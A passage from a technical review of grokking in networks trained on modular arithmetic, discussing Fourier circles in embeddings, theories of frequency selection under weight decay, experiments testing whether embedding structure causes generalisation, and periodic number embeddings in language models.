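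Sharing can't be the whole explanation, since a shared matrix of perfect circles would still pass. The paper's description of the model also lists the output weights separately from the embeddings. The measurement may also have missed some circles. To keep the fit from becoming trivial, the researchers used only the strongest principal components, eight for this transformer, so any circles outside those eight directions would not count.

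A more direct test would be a Fourier transform with the tokens ordered by exponent. In this example, all 48 non-zero elements are powers of 2 + i, so multiplying them is again equivalent to adding their exponents, this time modulo 48. Circles in that order would look irregular if the tokens were listed by their real and imaginary parts.

A network may therefore still have the structure when the score in one layer is constant, or when the spectrum is flat in one token order. The structure can also form entirely outside the embeddings. Furuta and colleagues found that transformers with frozen random embeddings still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication, and developed similar Fourier patterns in their output weights.

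## Why a few frequencies win during training

All frequencies are equivalent in addition modulo a prime, because relabelling the tokens turns the circle for one frequency into the circle for any other. Yet the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed for p = 113 kept only five of the 56 available frequencies. Something in the random initialisation or in training must determine which ones survive, and something must keep their number small. The theories explain which frequencies survive much better than they explain why so few do.

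### Following every circle from the start

Ding and colleagues tracked the strength |F_k|² of every frequency in the embedding matrix throughout training. Their standard network has 59 tokens with 128 coordinates each. It concatenates the embeddings of a and b and feeds them to an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained it on 80% of the table with strong weight decay. The random starting embedding contains all 29 frequencies at roughly equal strength. After training, three to five remained and the others had shrunk almost to zero.

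To measure the effect of the starting embedding, the researchers drew ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the MLP's starting weights and the choice of training pairs. A frequency's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of networks in which it survived. Small initial differences therefore had a large effect, since the strengths in a random embedding of this size typically differ from their average by only about 9%. A frequency survived nearly every time when the researchers scaled it well above the others before training, and rarely when they scaled it far down.

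Predicting which frequencies survive in a single run is harder than predicting the average over 50 runs, which removes most of the random variation. Ding and colleagues therefore added a second predictor, the change in a frequency's strength over the first few training steps. A linear classifier using both predictors was right 83.8% of the time. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency won't survive is right 83 to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is informative only if the data contained similar numbers of frequencies that survived and frequencies that didn't.

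Whether a circle survives training also depends on which others are present. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues removed every frequency from the initial embedding except the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run from the same initialization. Some of the missing frequencies grew back during training, and the network ended with four circles. When they kept the two strongest frequencies, the network ended with only those two circles and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. When they kept two random frequencies instead, it ended with at least three circles.

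### Why a neuron gains from using one frequency

One way to explain the circles is to identify which finished network is best. A network's margin is the smallest amount, across inputs, by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong logit, for a fixed total size of the weights. With very weak weight decay, the network that minimises the loss plus the weight penalty has almost the largest possible margin, so one can work out its form without following training.

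Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, did this for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron computes (u_a + v_b)² and adds w_c times the result to the logit for c. The theorem requires at least 4(p−1) neurons and the complete addition table, and it measures the size of the weights by adding the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the usual squares. Every network with the largest margin then has two properties:

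- The weights u, v and w of each neuron are pure waves at one shared frequency, and the phases of u and v add up to that of w.
- Every non-zero frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The first property follows from a comparison of powers. When the phases match, a neuron's contribution to the average margin is proportional to

Σ_k U_k V_k W_k,

where U_k, V_k and W_k are the strengths of frequency k in its three sets of weights. The limit on its size applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its budget equally between n frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √n, each product by n√n, and the sum of the n products by √n. A neuron that uses two frequencies instead of one therefore loses 29% of its contribution.

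The second property holds because the margin is measured against the highest-scoring wrong answer. To maximize the margin, every wrong answer must score below the correct one by the same amount, and only an equal mixture of all frequencies achieves this.

Networks that Morwani and colleagues trained under these conditions approached the predicted margin, and each neuron was almost perfectly confined to a single frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, a typical neuron for p = 71 still had about 90% of its strength at one frequency. Margin maximisation therefore gives a good reason for neurons to specialise, but it also predicts that every frequency appears, which is too many for networks trained in the ordinary way. By a similar theorem, networks for S5 should use all the non-trivial representations, but none of the 50 ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the six-dimensional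 one.

### The race inside a neuron, step by step

He and colleagues follow training itself in a similar two-layer network. Neuron m has an input weight θ_m[a] for every token and an output weight ξ_m[c] for every answer, and the logit for c is

Σ_m ξ_m[c] (θ_m[a] + θ_m[b])².

The derivation assumes the usual cross-entropy loss over the complete table, no weight decay, and weights that start very small and change in tiny steps.

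1. While the weights are small, all logits are close to zero and every answer has a probability of about 1/p. Lowering the loss then means raising the right logits relative to the average logit. Since the neurons' contributions simply add up, each neuron learns as if it were alone.

2. Split each neuron's weights into waves. At frequency k, let the input wave have size α and phase φ, and the output wave size β and phase ψ. When one sums over the whole table, products of waves with different frequencies cancel. Apart from a constant factor, the quantity that training increases is

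 Σ_k α_k² β_k cos D_k, where D_k = 2φ_k − ψ_k.

 The frequencies within a neuron therefore don't affect one another either. D measures how badly the two layers' phases match.

3. Moving uphill on this quantity gives three equations for each frequency:

 dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

 dβ/dt = pα² cos D

 dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

 (The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its own conservation law requires a plus.)

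4. The last equation turns D towards zero, so cos D approaches 1. Both waves then grow at rates proportional to products of their sizes, which is faster than exponential growth.

5. Small head starts therefore become large. Take two frequencies with matched phases, one of which starts 10% larger. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold.

He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate with high probability. The time this takes is roughly proportional to log p / p, divided by the size of the starting weights. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, although the losing frequencies also grow, but too slowly to keep up.

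Neurons in their experiments also kept their main frequency with ReLU instead of the square, and only weak waves appeared at multiples of that frequency. But a neuron doesn't always settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies one ReLU neuron trained on the whole table without weight decay. For every prime from 5 upwards, there is a positive probability that only one pair activates the neuron at the start and that training then switches it off permanently. Its weights then stop changing, with their strength spread over all frequencies, exactly evenly in the simplest case. In a second construction, which Memana developed with GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron stays active but only memorises one pair. A single neuron can't learn the table, so these examples don't show how common such neurons are in large networks.

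The race between frequencies decides only which one each neuron uses. In He and colleagues' network for p = 23, each of the 512 neurons settled on one frequency, but together they covered all 11. Using more frequencies lowered the loss. With 128 neurons of fixed size, the loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.029 on average for four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11. In their later work on group composition, the neurons also spread almost evenly over the non-trivial frequencies.

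### Weight decay as a deadline

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* arrives at a similar competition between frequencies without assuming in advance that Fourier waves matter. For each fixed a, adding a shifts the list of answers by a places. The Fourier waves are the patterns that every such shift only multiplies by a number, so they come from the training table itself.

The study then adds weight decay of strength λ. In the equations for small weights, a change of variables shows that the frequencies compete as they did without decay, but in a rescaled time that advances more and more slowly and never passes a limit proportional to 1/λ. A frequency that would need longer than this to start growing rapidly never does so, and if this is true of every frequency in a neuron, the neuron's weights shrink towards zero.

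In the experiments, most neurons did shrink while a few grew, and each of those concentrated on a single frequency. The training set contained 80% of the table, with a tenth of its labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted even the random labels and got every held-out pair wrong. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it still fitted the random labels but also generalised, and at 0.0005 it generalised without fitting them. At 0.001 training failed to converge, as one would expect if almost no frequency had enough time to grow.

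### Weight decay as the source of a remaining error

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give weight decay a more constructive role. Their theory uses squared error and starts when the network has already fitted its training set. By pulling the weights towards zero, weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets. For a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of a target pattern that remains as error is

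2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where Λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights can move the output along that pattern. (λ here includes a scaling factor.) With λ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 1 is left with an error of 2%, while one with Λ = 0.02 is left with 50%. The formula is exact if Λ stays fixed. In a real network, the remaining error keeps changing the features, and the theory assumes that this raises Λ for the patterns that the task needs. Accuracy on held-out pairs rises once Λ is large enough.

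The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues tested this for p = 23 on grids of 7,560 settings for MLPs and 1,890 for transformers, and the networks that grokked followed the prediction in both. These results support the theory's predicted timing more than its proposed mechanism because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features can show the same scaling.

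The equations also describe only one frequency at a time. In modular addition, every frequency is equally strong in the target. If the remaining error affected them all in the same way, they would all approach the same Λ, and the weaker ones would catch up. The theory can therefore explain why features continue to develop after memorisation, but not why most frequencies disappear.

### Why only a handful survive

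None of these theorems covers the selection of frequencies in a transformer with trained embeddings, which is where the number is smallest.

| Network | Trained embeddings | Frequencies available | Frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, two-layer network | No | 11 | 11 |
| Ding and colleagues, MLP | Yes | 29 | 3–5 |
| Chughtai and colleagues, MLPs for p = 113 | Yes | 56 | 10–15 |
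| Chughtai and colleagues, transformers for p = 113 | Yes | 56 | 3–4 |
| Nanda and colleagues, main transformer | Yes | 56 | 5 |

The comparison is confounded because He and colleagues also trained this network on the complete table without weight decay. But independent races in each neuron cannot explain the last row. If each of 512 neurons learned one of 56 frequencies at random, the chance that at least one frequency went unused would be below 1%. The neurons in the transformer must have influenced which frequencies the others learned. Shared embeddings are an obvious way for this to happen, since a circle that grows in the embedding matrix becomes easier for every neuron to use.

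A rough calculation for ideal networks suggests why trained embeddings end up with only a few frequencies. Suppose that a circle's strength in the logits is the product of its sizes in all the weight matrices it passes through, and that weight decay penalises the sum of the squares of those sizes. A ReLU network without trained embeddings has two such matrices, and the minimum penalty for a total strength S is proportional to S, however many circles share it. Trained embeddings add a third matrix, and the minimum penalty for m equal circles becomes proportional to m^(1/3) S^(2/3), which increases with each added circle.

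Extra circles also have a benefit, because they lower the strength needed to keep the worst wrong answer at a given distance. For p = 113 and a lead of 1, the figures are:

| Circles | Total strength needed, and cost with two matrices | Cost with three matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 647 | 75 |
| 5 (those of Nanda and colleagues) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 56 | 0.99 | 3.8 |

The units are arbitrary, so only figures in the same column are comparable. With two matrices, using all 56 circles gives the lowest figure, in line with the margin theorem. With three, the five circles give a lower figure than either extreme. Each further matrix increases the penalty for extra circles, which may be why the transformers of Chughtai and colleagues kept fewer frequencies than their MLPs.

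The calculation compares finished networks and leaves out how training reaches them. For example, it doesn't explain why more circles survived when Ding and colleagues gave each token more coordinates. They suggest that the circles compete for coordinates.

The training method also affects how many frequencies a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks for p = 31, which has 15 frequencies, and counted how many of the strongest ones each network needed to reach 95% of its full test accuracy. The average was 6.7 with ordinary backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, and 9.3 with a different learning rule called DFC.

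The task itself doesn't require several circles either. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that a network with sine functions in place of ReLUs can do modular addition perfectly with two hidden neurons, enough for the cosine and sine of a single frequency. Their proof shows that such weights exist, but it doesn't show that training keeps only one frequency.

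### How far the start decides the winners

A frequency's initial advantage can come from the fixed input code rather than the trainable weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) encodes each number using three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. A two-layer network for p = 20 learned the three frequencies one at a time, strongest first, as the theory predicts. This is a clean test of the order of learning, but the code excluded every other frequency from the start.

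The order of the training examples can also matter. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) trained a network on addition modulo 9,973, with the examples in a fixed order based on steps of 99. By the third pass through the data, frequency 101 was the strongest in the embeddings. At that frequency, a step of 99 goes almost exactly once around the circle, since 99 × 101 = 9,999, which is close to 9,973. Multiples of 101 followed, including 202, 404 and 808. An early lead does not always last. With a fixed random order, frequency 2,205 led by the seventh pass, but 3,234 had overtaken it by the end.

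He et al. describe the trained predictor as entirely determined by the random initialisation. That fits their setting, where every training step uses the complete table and the equations add no randomness after initialisation. In larger networks, the outcome can be more sensitive to small numerical differences. Two otherwise identical runs by 575-lab ended up with different numbers of frequencies, apparently because of rounding, and no measurement of the starting weights could have predicted this.

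There is also no general formula for the odds that a given frequency survives training. Memana describes the broader problem as finding which representations of any finite group training selects, and with what probabilities. Ding and colleagues' survival rates estimate these probabilities for one network design.

### Whether selection needs weight decay

On the complete table, neurons settle on single frequencies without weight decay, as the race predicts. Reducing the embeddings to a few circles, however, depends on weight decay. When Ding and colleagues set it to zero, all the frequencies survived and the network did not generalise. As they raised it from zero, the number of surviving circles gradually fell. In their standard runs, the loss had almost stopped affecting the embeddings after 1,000 steps, and from then on weight decay was the main force removing the losing frequencies.

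Weight decay is not strictly necessary for generalisation, however, since the slow division run of Power and colleagues generalised without it. The theory of Pracher and colleagues allows for this. With squared error, a network without weight decay can fit its training set exactly, and then the gradient is zero and learning stops. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic a small gradient remains. That gradient might eventually select the same kind of features, in which case weight decay would mainly speed up training. Power and colleagues did not report the frequencies in their division network, so we can't tell from their run whether it also ended with only a few.

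## Does the structure cause the generalisation?

Networks that generalise on modular arithmetic usually have circular embeddings. This does not show that a network needs structured embeddings to generalise, or that the slow growth of the structure explains why generalisation comes late. Removing the key frequencies from a trained network destroys its accuracy, but this shows only that this particular network depends on them. Testing the two stronger claims requires experiments that intervene before or during training.

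In those experiments, networks generalised without any structure in their token embeddings, as long as later weights could supply it. Structure that matched the task shortened or removed the delay, but most interventions also changed the number of dimensions, the size of the weights or the information available to the network.

### Freezing the embeddings

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta and colleagues' transformers still grokked with frozen random embeddings, which had 128 coordinates for each of 97 tokens. Structure in the token embeddings is therefore not necessary for grokking.

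Later layers can receive circles even when the embeddings are random, because the embeddings reach the rest of the network only through further weight matrices. If E is the embedding matrix and W is the next linear layer, everything after that layer depends on the product EW. A matrix can map 97 random vectors with 128 coordinates to any 97 points, so some W maps them onto perfect circles. In a transformer, several matrices take the embeddings as input, and each can produce its own circles.

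This argument holds only if the embedding has at least as many coordinates as there are tokens. If a frozen random embedding had only eight coordinates, EW would have at most eight independent directions, each a mixture of all frequencies, and no W could turn them into clean circles. Freezing embeddings of that size would be a much harder test of whether generalisation requires structured embeddings.

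Freezing also changes how the network learns. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to EW. One small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the product by approximately

−η(E Eᵀ G + G Wᵀ W).

The first term comes from the change in W and the second from the change in E, so freezing E removes the second term and keeps E Eᵀ constant. In a random embedding, E Eᵀ gives every frequency about the same weight. In a trained one, it grows along the circles that E already contains, which makes those circles grow faster. This feedback is a reason to expect structure in trained embeddings even though the task doesn't require it. It may also explain why the MLPs of AlquBoj and colleagues learned slowly with frozen embeddings. They attribute this to limited flexibility, but their embeddings had more coordinates than tokens, so the product EW was as flexible as before.

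### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in a kernel method, which has no trained token embeddings. Each input x is a pair of one-hot vectors, one for a and one for b. A matrix M defines how similar two inputs are, for example by (xᵀMx′)². The method repeats two steps:

1. Fit all the training pairs exactly, using the current similarity.
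2. Measure how sensitive the fitted predictions are to each input coordinate, average the products of these sensitivities over the training pairs, and use the square root of the resulting matrix as the new M.

For p = 61, the training error was zero at every iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then jumped to 100%, but M was already becoming more regular during those iterations. Training used no weight decay and no gradient descent on weights, so neither is essential for a delay of this kind.

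The final M consists of four 61 × 61 blocks. In the two that link a with b, the entries follow a circulant pattern, which for addition means that they depend only on the difference between the two numbers. The other two blocks compare numbers within the same operand and have one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Under M, every value of a is therefore equally far from every other, as with one-hot vectors, and a plot of these values would show no circle. All the arithmetic structure is in the blocks that link a with b.

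A short calculation shows why the link is enough. Compare a new pair (a, b) with a training pair (a′, b′) that has different numbers in both places. Before squaring, their similarity is

constant + c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b),

where c lists the entries of the circulant block. The two differences are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. Squaring creates the product of the two c terms, which is larger on average when both are the same number. Pairs with the same answer therefore tend to be more similar.

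The calculation works even if the values of c are random. This fits another finding by Mallinar and colleagues, that ordinary kernel machines easily learn modular arithmetic when given random circulant features. A random circulant matrix contains all frequencies at various strengths, so generalisation doesn't require a few clean circles either.

Transforming the inputs with random matrices of this type also greatly shortened the training of neural networks. Such a matrix is almost always invertible, so it discards no information about the inputs, and the network can still memorise as well as before. The result is therefore unusually good evidence that geometry affects training speed, though the geometry is that of pairs of operands rather than a single set of tokens.

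### Supplying structure in advance

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, compared four ready-made codes for the numbers modulo 113. They trained a plain feed-forward network with each, on a quarter of the addition table:

| Code | Information in the code | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | None | Sharp, delayed rise |
| OpenAI text embedding | General facts about numbers | Sharp, delayed rise |
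| Binary digits | Numerical order | Gradual improvement |
| Cosines and sines at chosen frequencies | The circles | Rises with training accuracy |

When the network was given the circles, it memorised and generalised at the same time. But the codes also differ in size. Binary digits take up seven coordinates and one-hot vectors take up 113, and having fewer coordinates might make memorising harder. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the binary code removed the sharp transition for addition but not for multiplication.

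AlquBoj and colleagues conclude that embedding layers cause the delay in generalisation, because their MLP learned addition without a delay when given plain numbers but with a delay when given learned embeddings. But plain numbers already lie in order along a line, which helps with addition and not with multiplication. Xu and colleagues also found a delay in a one-hot network that has no separate embedding layer.

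Moving embeddings between tasks gives a better-controlled comparison. Furuta and colleagues froze the embeddings of a grokked network and trained the rest of a new network on a different operation. Embeddings from addition sped up learning subtraction, and vice versa. Transfer between either of these and multiplication was harmful, and some combinations did not grok even when trained on 90% of the operation table.

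An embedding moved from an addition network to a multiplication network arranges the tokens in the right kind of circles but in the wrong order. The embedding has the same size and dimension whichever task it is moved to, so the different outcomes must come from how well its geometry matches the task.

Multiplication did better with random embeddings than with grokked addition embeddings partly because the addition embeddings have lost the dimensions that multiplication needs. A grokked addition embedding is strong in only a few frequencies, but a circle in exponent order needs every frequency equally, as the Gauss sums showed. The next layer therefore can't easily rebuild that circle from an addition embedding.

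Structure can also reduce the amount of data a network needs to generalise. Furuta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 30% of the table, and these reached only 3.1% test accuracy on 2a + b, 3.3% on 2a + 3b and 6.1% on ab + b. Networks with frozen parts from an addition network generalised on the first two tasks, and networks with frozen parts from a multiplication network generalised on ab + b. However, the frozen parts had been trained on another network's training set, so they gave the new networks indirect access to more examples.

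Xu and colleagues avoid the extra data with a method called GrokTransfer. They first train a small network on the same examples until it partly generalises. The large network's embedding matrix then starts as the product AB, where A is the small network's embedding and B is random. Training adjusts both A and B. On modular addition, this nearly eliminated the delay between memorising and generalising.

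They also prove a version of this for a simpler task, in which the label is the product of two signs hidden among many noise coordinates. A network with three hidden neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy on this task, but a larger network that uses the small network's first layer as an embedding can generalise without delay. The proof relies on a property of the small network that they measured but did not derive.

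GrokTransfer changes more than the starting geometry, because the product AB also limits the embedding to as many dimensions as the small network had. The small network must begin generalising first, so some of the delay before generalisation occurs there, where training takes less compute.

### Letting the embeddings learn faster

AlquBoj and colleagues propose that embeddings lag behind because of how training updates them. When each step uses a small batch of examples, a token that isn't in the batch gets no gradient from the loss, but weight decay still shrinks its embedding. To test this, they compared ways of choosing the training examples. With small batches, covering the tokens evenly led to faster generalisation than choosing examples at random, but the advantage mostly disappeared with batches of more than 512 examples. With very uneven coverage, the networks fit the training set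 but didn't generalise well.

Rare updates may add to a delay, but they can't be its general cause. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, as did Furuta and colleagues, and their networks still grokked.

The other part of the proposal concerns the product EW. The gradient for E depends on W and the gradient for W on E, so a poor state of one slows the other. AlquBoj and colleagues estimate that balanced learning requires

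η_E / η_W ∝ (σ_E / σ_W) × (f_W / f_E),

where the η's are learning rates, the σ's are the largest singular values of the two matrices, and the f's are the frequencies with which training updates them. This estimate guided their choice of a tenfold learning rate for the embeddings. The resulting speed-up fits a race between embeddings and decoder, but the intervention imposes no geometry, so it doesn't show which feature of the embeddings matters.

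### Geometry built into the architecture

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, modified the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed for p = 113. The modified network rescales its internal vectors to length 1 before and after each layer, so only their direction can carry information. It also rescales the output weights and keeps every logit between −10 and 10. In some runs, ten of the 128 embedding coordinates were initialised as cosines and sines at five frequencies. The table gives the average number of epochs before generalisation, over ten seeds, for two learning rates.

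| Network | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer normalisation | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Spherical, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Spherical, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Spherical, with weight decay and initial circles | 2,120 | 800 |
| Spherical, no weight decay, with initial circles | 2,100 | 711 |

In the spherical networks, training and test accuracy rose together. An ordinary network with output weights rescaled to limit the logits still had a long memorisation phase, so limiting the logits was not enough to produce this effect.

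The spherical constraint stops the network from using vector length, and it also changes the scale of the activations and the effective learning rate. It does not force the tokens onto a circle, because a sphere in 128 dimensions has room for almost any arrangement, including one-hot vectors. The initial circles test structured embeddings more directly, and at the lower learning rate they reduced the number of epochs by only 12 to 15%. They might have helped more in an ordinary network, since the spherical constraint had already removed most of the delay.

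Neater circles inside the network don't go with faster generalisation either. In the spherical network with weight decay, no main frequency explained more than about 29% of the variance of the MLP's activity, compared with up to 54% in the ordinary network, which took far longer to generalise.

Yildirim used the permutations of five objects as a control. At a learning rate of 0.001, eight of ten ordinary networks generalised within 100,000 epochs, but none of the spherical ones did, although they fitted their training sets perfectly. Yildirim attributes the failure to a mismatch between the sphere and the group's structure. However, that structure does fit on a sphere, because one can write every irreducible representation with length-preserving matrices. The squared entries of such a d × d matrix add up to d, so all 120 permutations get vectors of the same length. The control shows that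 the spherical constraint doesn't speed up generalisation on every task, but the reason for the failure remains open.

In a separate experiment, Yildirim fixed the attention so that a, b and the equals sign each received a third. All ten ordinary networks reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 epochs, without the usual plateau. According to Yildirim, equal attention works because it builds in the rule that a + b = b + a.

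The results for permutations contradict this explanation. A network that gave ab and ba the same answer could get at most about 67% of the held-out products right, because most pairs of permutations don't commute, but ordinary networks with equal attention reached 99%. These networks must still receive information about the order, probably through the tokens' positions. Manir and Rupa's network has the rule built in, because it sums its two input embeddings, and it still grokked late, so building in the rule isn't enough to remove the delay.

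### Forcing the dimension down

In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii tries to control the dimension of a network's hidden layers directly. An extra term in the loss penalises the variance of each hidden layer outside its d strongest directions. In the main experiments, this penalty starts only after 1,000 or 2,000 steps, when the network has had time to fit its training set. The penalty does not apply to the token embeddings.

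For addition modulo 97, the penalty reduced the average time to generalisation from 362,100 steps to 6,900 in an MLP, and from 66,400 to 33,000 in a transformer. Similar speed-ups occurred for division and permutations.

Kazanskii also reports that the dimension always fell before the network generalised. In the four ordinary MLP runs that generalised, the effective dimension of the last hidden layer had halved by step 19,100 on average, but generalisation came only at step 283,400. Such an early drop may be necessary for generalisation, but it can't have triggered the rise in accuracy about 264,000 steps later. With the penalty, the gap was 2,000 to 3,000 steps.

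Several results make it unlikely that dimension alone is responsible for the speed-up:

- Simply raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the MLP's average to 27,200 steps.
- Keeping 64 of the 128 directions free of the penalty worked as well as keeping 16, at about 7,000 steps each. With only two, the average was 17,000.
- The penalty uses the absolute amount of variance, so a network can also lower it by shrinking its activations.
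- In wider transformers the penalty was harmful. At widths of 64 and 128, only two and one of five runs generalised with it, while all five did without it.

In Truong's fastest MLPs, the effective dimension of the token embeddings collapsed only after grokking. Hidden layers can therefore become simpler before generalisation and the embeddings after it. AlquBoj and colleagues measured the rank of the product EW, which lies between the embeddings and the hidden layers. The rank fell under all three training settings they compared, and they conclude that rank alone doesn't explain grokking.

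### Symmetry before geometry

Hwang and Park argue that generalisation comes from learning the symmetries of the task, and that the geometry follows. For addition, the symmetries are commutativity and associativity. They found a threshold for violations of these rules, and similar thresholds in tasks where networks learned distances in a graph or comparisons between people's attributes.

Some of this agreement is automatic, since a network that adds correctly must be commutative and associative. Hwang and Park therefore also intervened in training by adding a term to the loss that penalised violations of these symmetries. Networks generalised earlier with this penalty than with penalties that encouraged low-dimensional or smooth embeddings. In an MLP trained on 80% of the table without weight decay, the symmetry penalty made generalisation up to 100 times faster.

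The penalty doesn't only change the geometry, however, because it can pass answers from training pairs to held-out ones. Suppose that 5 + 9 is held out, but 2 + 7 = 9, 5 + 2 = 7 and 7 + 7 = 14 are in the training set. Associativity then gives

5 + 9 = 5 + (2 + 7) = (5 + 2) + 7 = 14.

When p = 97 and 30% of the table is used for training, a held-out sum has 2.6 such derivations on average, and about 93% of held-out sums have at least one, so the penalty can in effect supply many of the missing labels. Any theory in which more data shortens the delay would predict the speed-up.

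Hwang and Park also offer a proof that the symmetries lead to a circular arrangement. But the proof assumes that the numbers lie within a continuous, one-dimensional group that closes on itself, which is already a circle. Without this assumption, correct and perfectly symmetrical answers don't determine the embeddings, as the networks with frozen random embeddings show.

The account is more convincing when it also includes low dimension, which Hwang and Park attribute mainly to weight decay. Embeddings that have both shift symmetry and few dimensions can contain only a few circles. In this version, the circles are mostly a consequence of generalisation, which agrees with Truong's measurements.

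### Rival explanations of the delay

Four other explanations start from the network's weights or its general way of learning, not from the geometry of the tokens. Three of them leave a natural place for circles:

| Explanation | What has to happen before generalisation | Role of structured embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | The weights shrink to a suitable size | None required |
| Circuit efficiency | A circuit that needs less weight replaces memorisation | Part of the efficient circuit |
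| From fixed to learned features | The features start to change substantially | Among the learned features |
| Two speeds | The internal representation catches up with the output layer | Possibly part of the slow representation |

*Omnigrok* attributes the delay in generalisation to weights that start out too large. Its main intervention, as Xu and colleagues describe it, holds the weights at a suitable overall size. This sped up generalisation but made training unstable and did not remove the sudden transition. The strong effect of weight decay in many experiments fits this explanation. But the kernel method of Mallinar and colleagues showed a delay even though it had no weights that needed to shrink, and in the network of He and colleagues, the total size of the weights was still growing when the test loss fell. Xu and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the starting weights did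 not remove the delay.

A more precise version is the norm-separation law of Xuan Khanh Truong and colleagues. As Yildirim presents it, the delay is proportional to

(1/γ) × log(size² of the memorising weights / size² of the generalising weights),

where γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. Yildirim argues that the spherical networks generalised early because they had no need for large memorising weights, which would make the logarithm zero. But the constraint applied to activations and left the weights themselves free. The fastest spherical networks also had no weight decay, so the formula would multiply an infinite factor by zero and predict nothing definite.

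Omnigrok also reported grokking on pictures of handwritten digits, which Chou and colleagues re-examined. The original set-up multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The last hidden layer at first became worse at separating the digits, and the final test accuracy was only around 80%. With ordinary starting weights and more data, the delay disappeared. Large starting weights can therefore cause a delay by damaging the network's existing representation of the digits, a different process from the slow formation of structure in modular addition.

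**Circuit efficiency.** Furuta and colleagues summarise Varma, Shah and colleagues as arguing that a generalising circuit produces higher logits than a memorising one for the same amount of weight. Weight decay then gradually shifts the network towards the generalising circuit. This is close to Nanda and colleagues' explanation. Unlike the weight-size account, it also predicts that below some training-set size, memorising should need less weight than generalising to produce the same logits, so weight decay would not favour generalising.

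Circles fit this account because a network can use them to compute the answer for every pair of inputs from the same few waves. Generalisation without weight decay is harder to explain, since no explicit penalty then favours the circuit with smaller weights. Training itself may still push the weights to be small, but more weakly.

**From fixed to learned features.** Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose that a network first fits its training set with nearly unchanged features, like a fixed kernel method, and only later learns new ones. The results of Mallinar and colleagues support the general idea, because their kernel machine failed on held-out pairs until its features changed. In a strict version of the proposal, the features would also stay nearly fixed until test accuracy begins to rise. Chou and colleagues measured an early improvement in the last hidden layer, which contradicts this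 version.

When a network's features start to change doesn't determine the delay either. Xu and colleagues tracked how far each network's kernel had moved from its starting point. The curves looked alike for all four number codes, but only two of the codes led to a sharp, delayed transition. Which features a network still has to learn apparently matters more than when it begins to change them.

Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves throughout training, but more slowly than the output layer adapts to the training examples. They measured how well the features would guide the output layer towards the right labels, separately for training and test examples. The gap between the two measurements was typically largest after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy rose. It was much smaller in comparable networks that generalised without a delay.

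If this is right, a better output layer should reveal generalisation early. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refitted output layers did so, although in transformers only when restricted to the strongest frequencies. The weight-size account does not obviously predict this, since refitting the output layer does not change the size of the earlier weights.

This account combines easily with circuit efficiency, because weight decay could cause the slow improvement in the representation. But "representation" here means the last hidden layer. It could improve through changes in the decoder while the token embeddings stay random, as they did in the frozen networks.

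## Number tokens in language models: periodic structure without a group task

Language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, which contains some sums but nothing like a group's complete operation table. Yet their number embeddings are periodic, and many models also place the months of the year on a circle. Something other than training on a group operation must explain these circles, so language models are a useful comparison for the small networks.

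### Periods that match decimal notation

GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI language model, has a single token for each number from 0 to 520. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) computed the Fourier spectrum of these tokens' embeddings and found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where a wave with period 10 repeats every 10 numbers. Other pretrained models had similar peaks. These periods match decimal notation, since any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

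Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so a circle of period 10 can supply only the last digit of a sum. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, then removed either fast waves (periods of about 10 or less) or slow ones from the outputs of its layers. Without fast waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 78.4%, and all the errors were smaller than 6. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and the errors were multiples of 10. The model therefore uses slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and fast waves to determine its last digit.

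They also trained networks on the same sums without full pretraining:

| Network | Number embeddings | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
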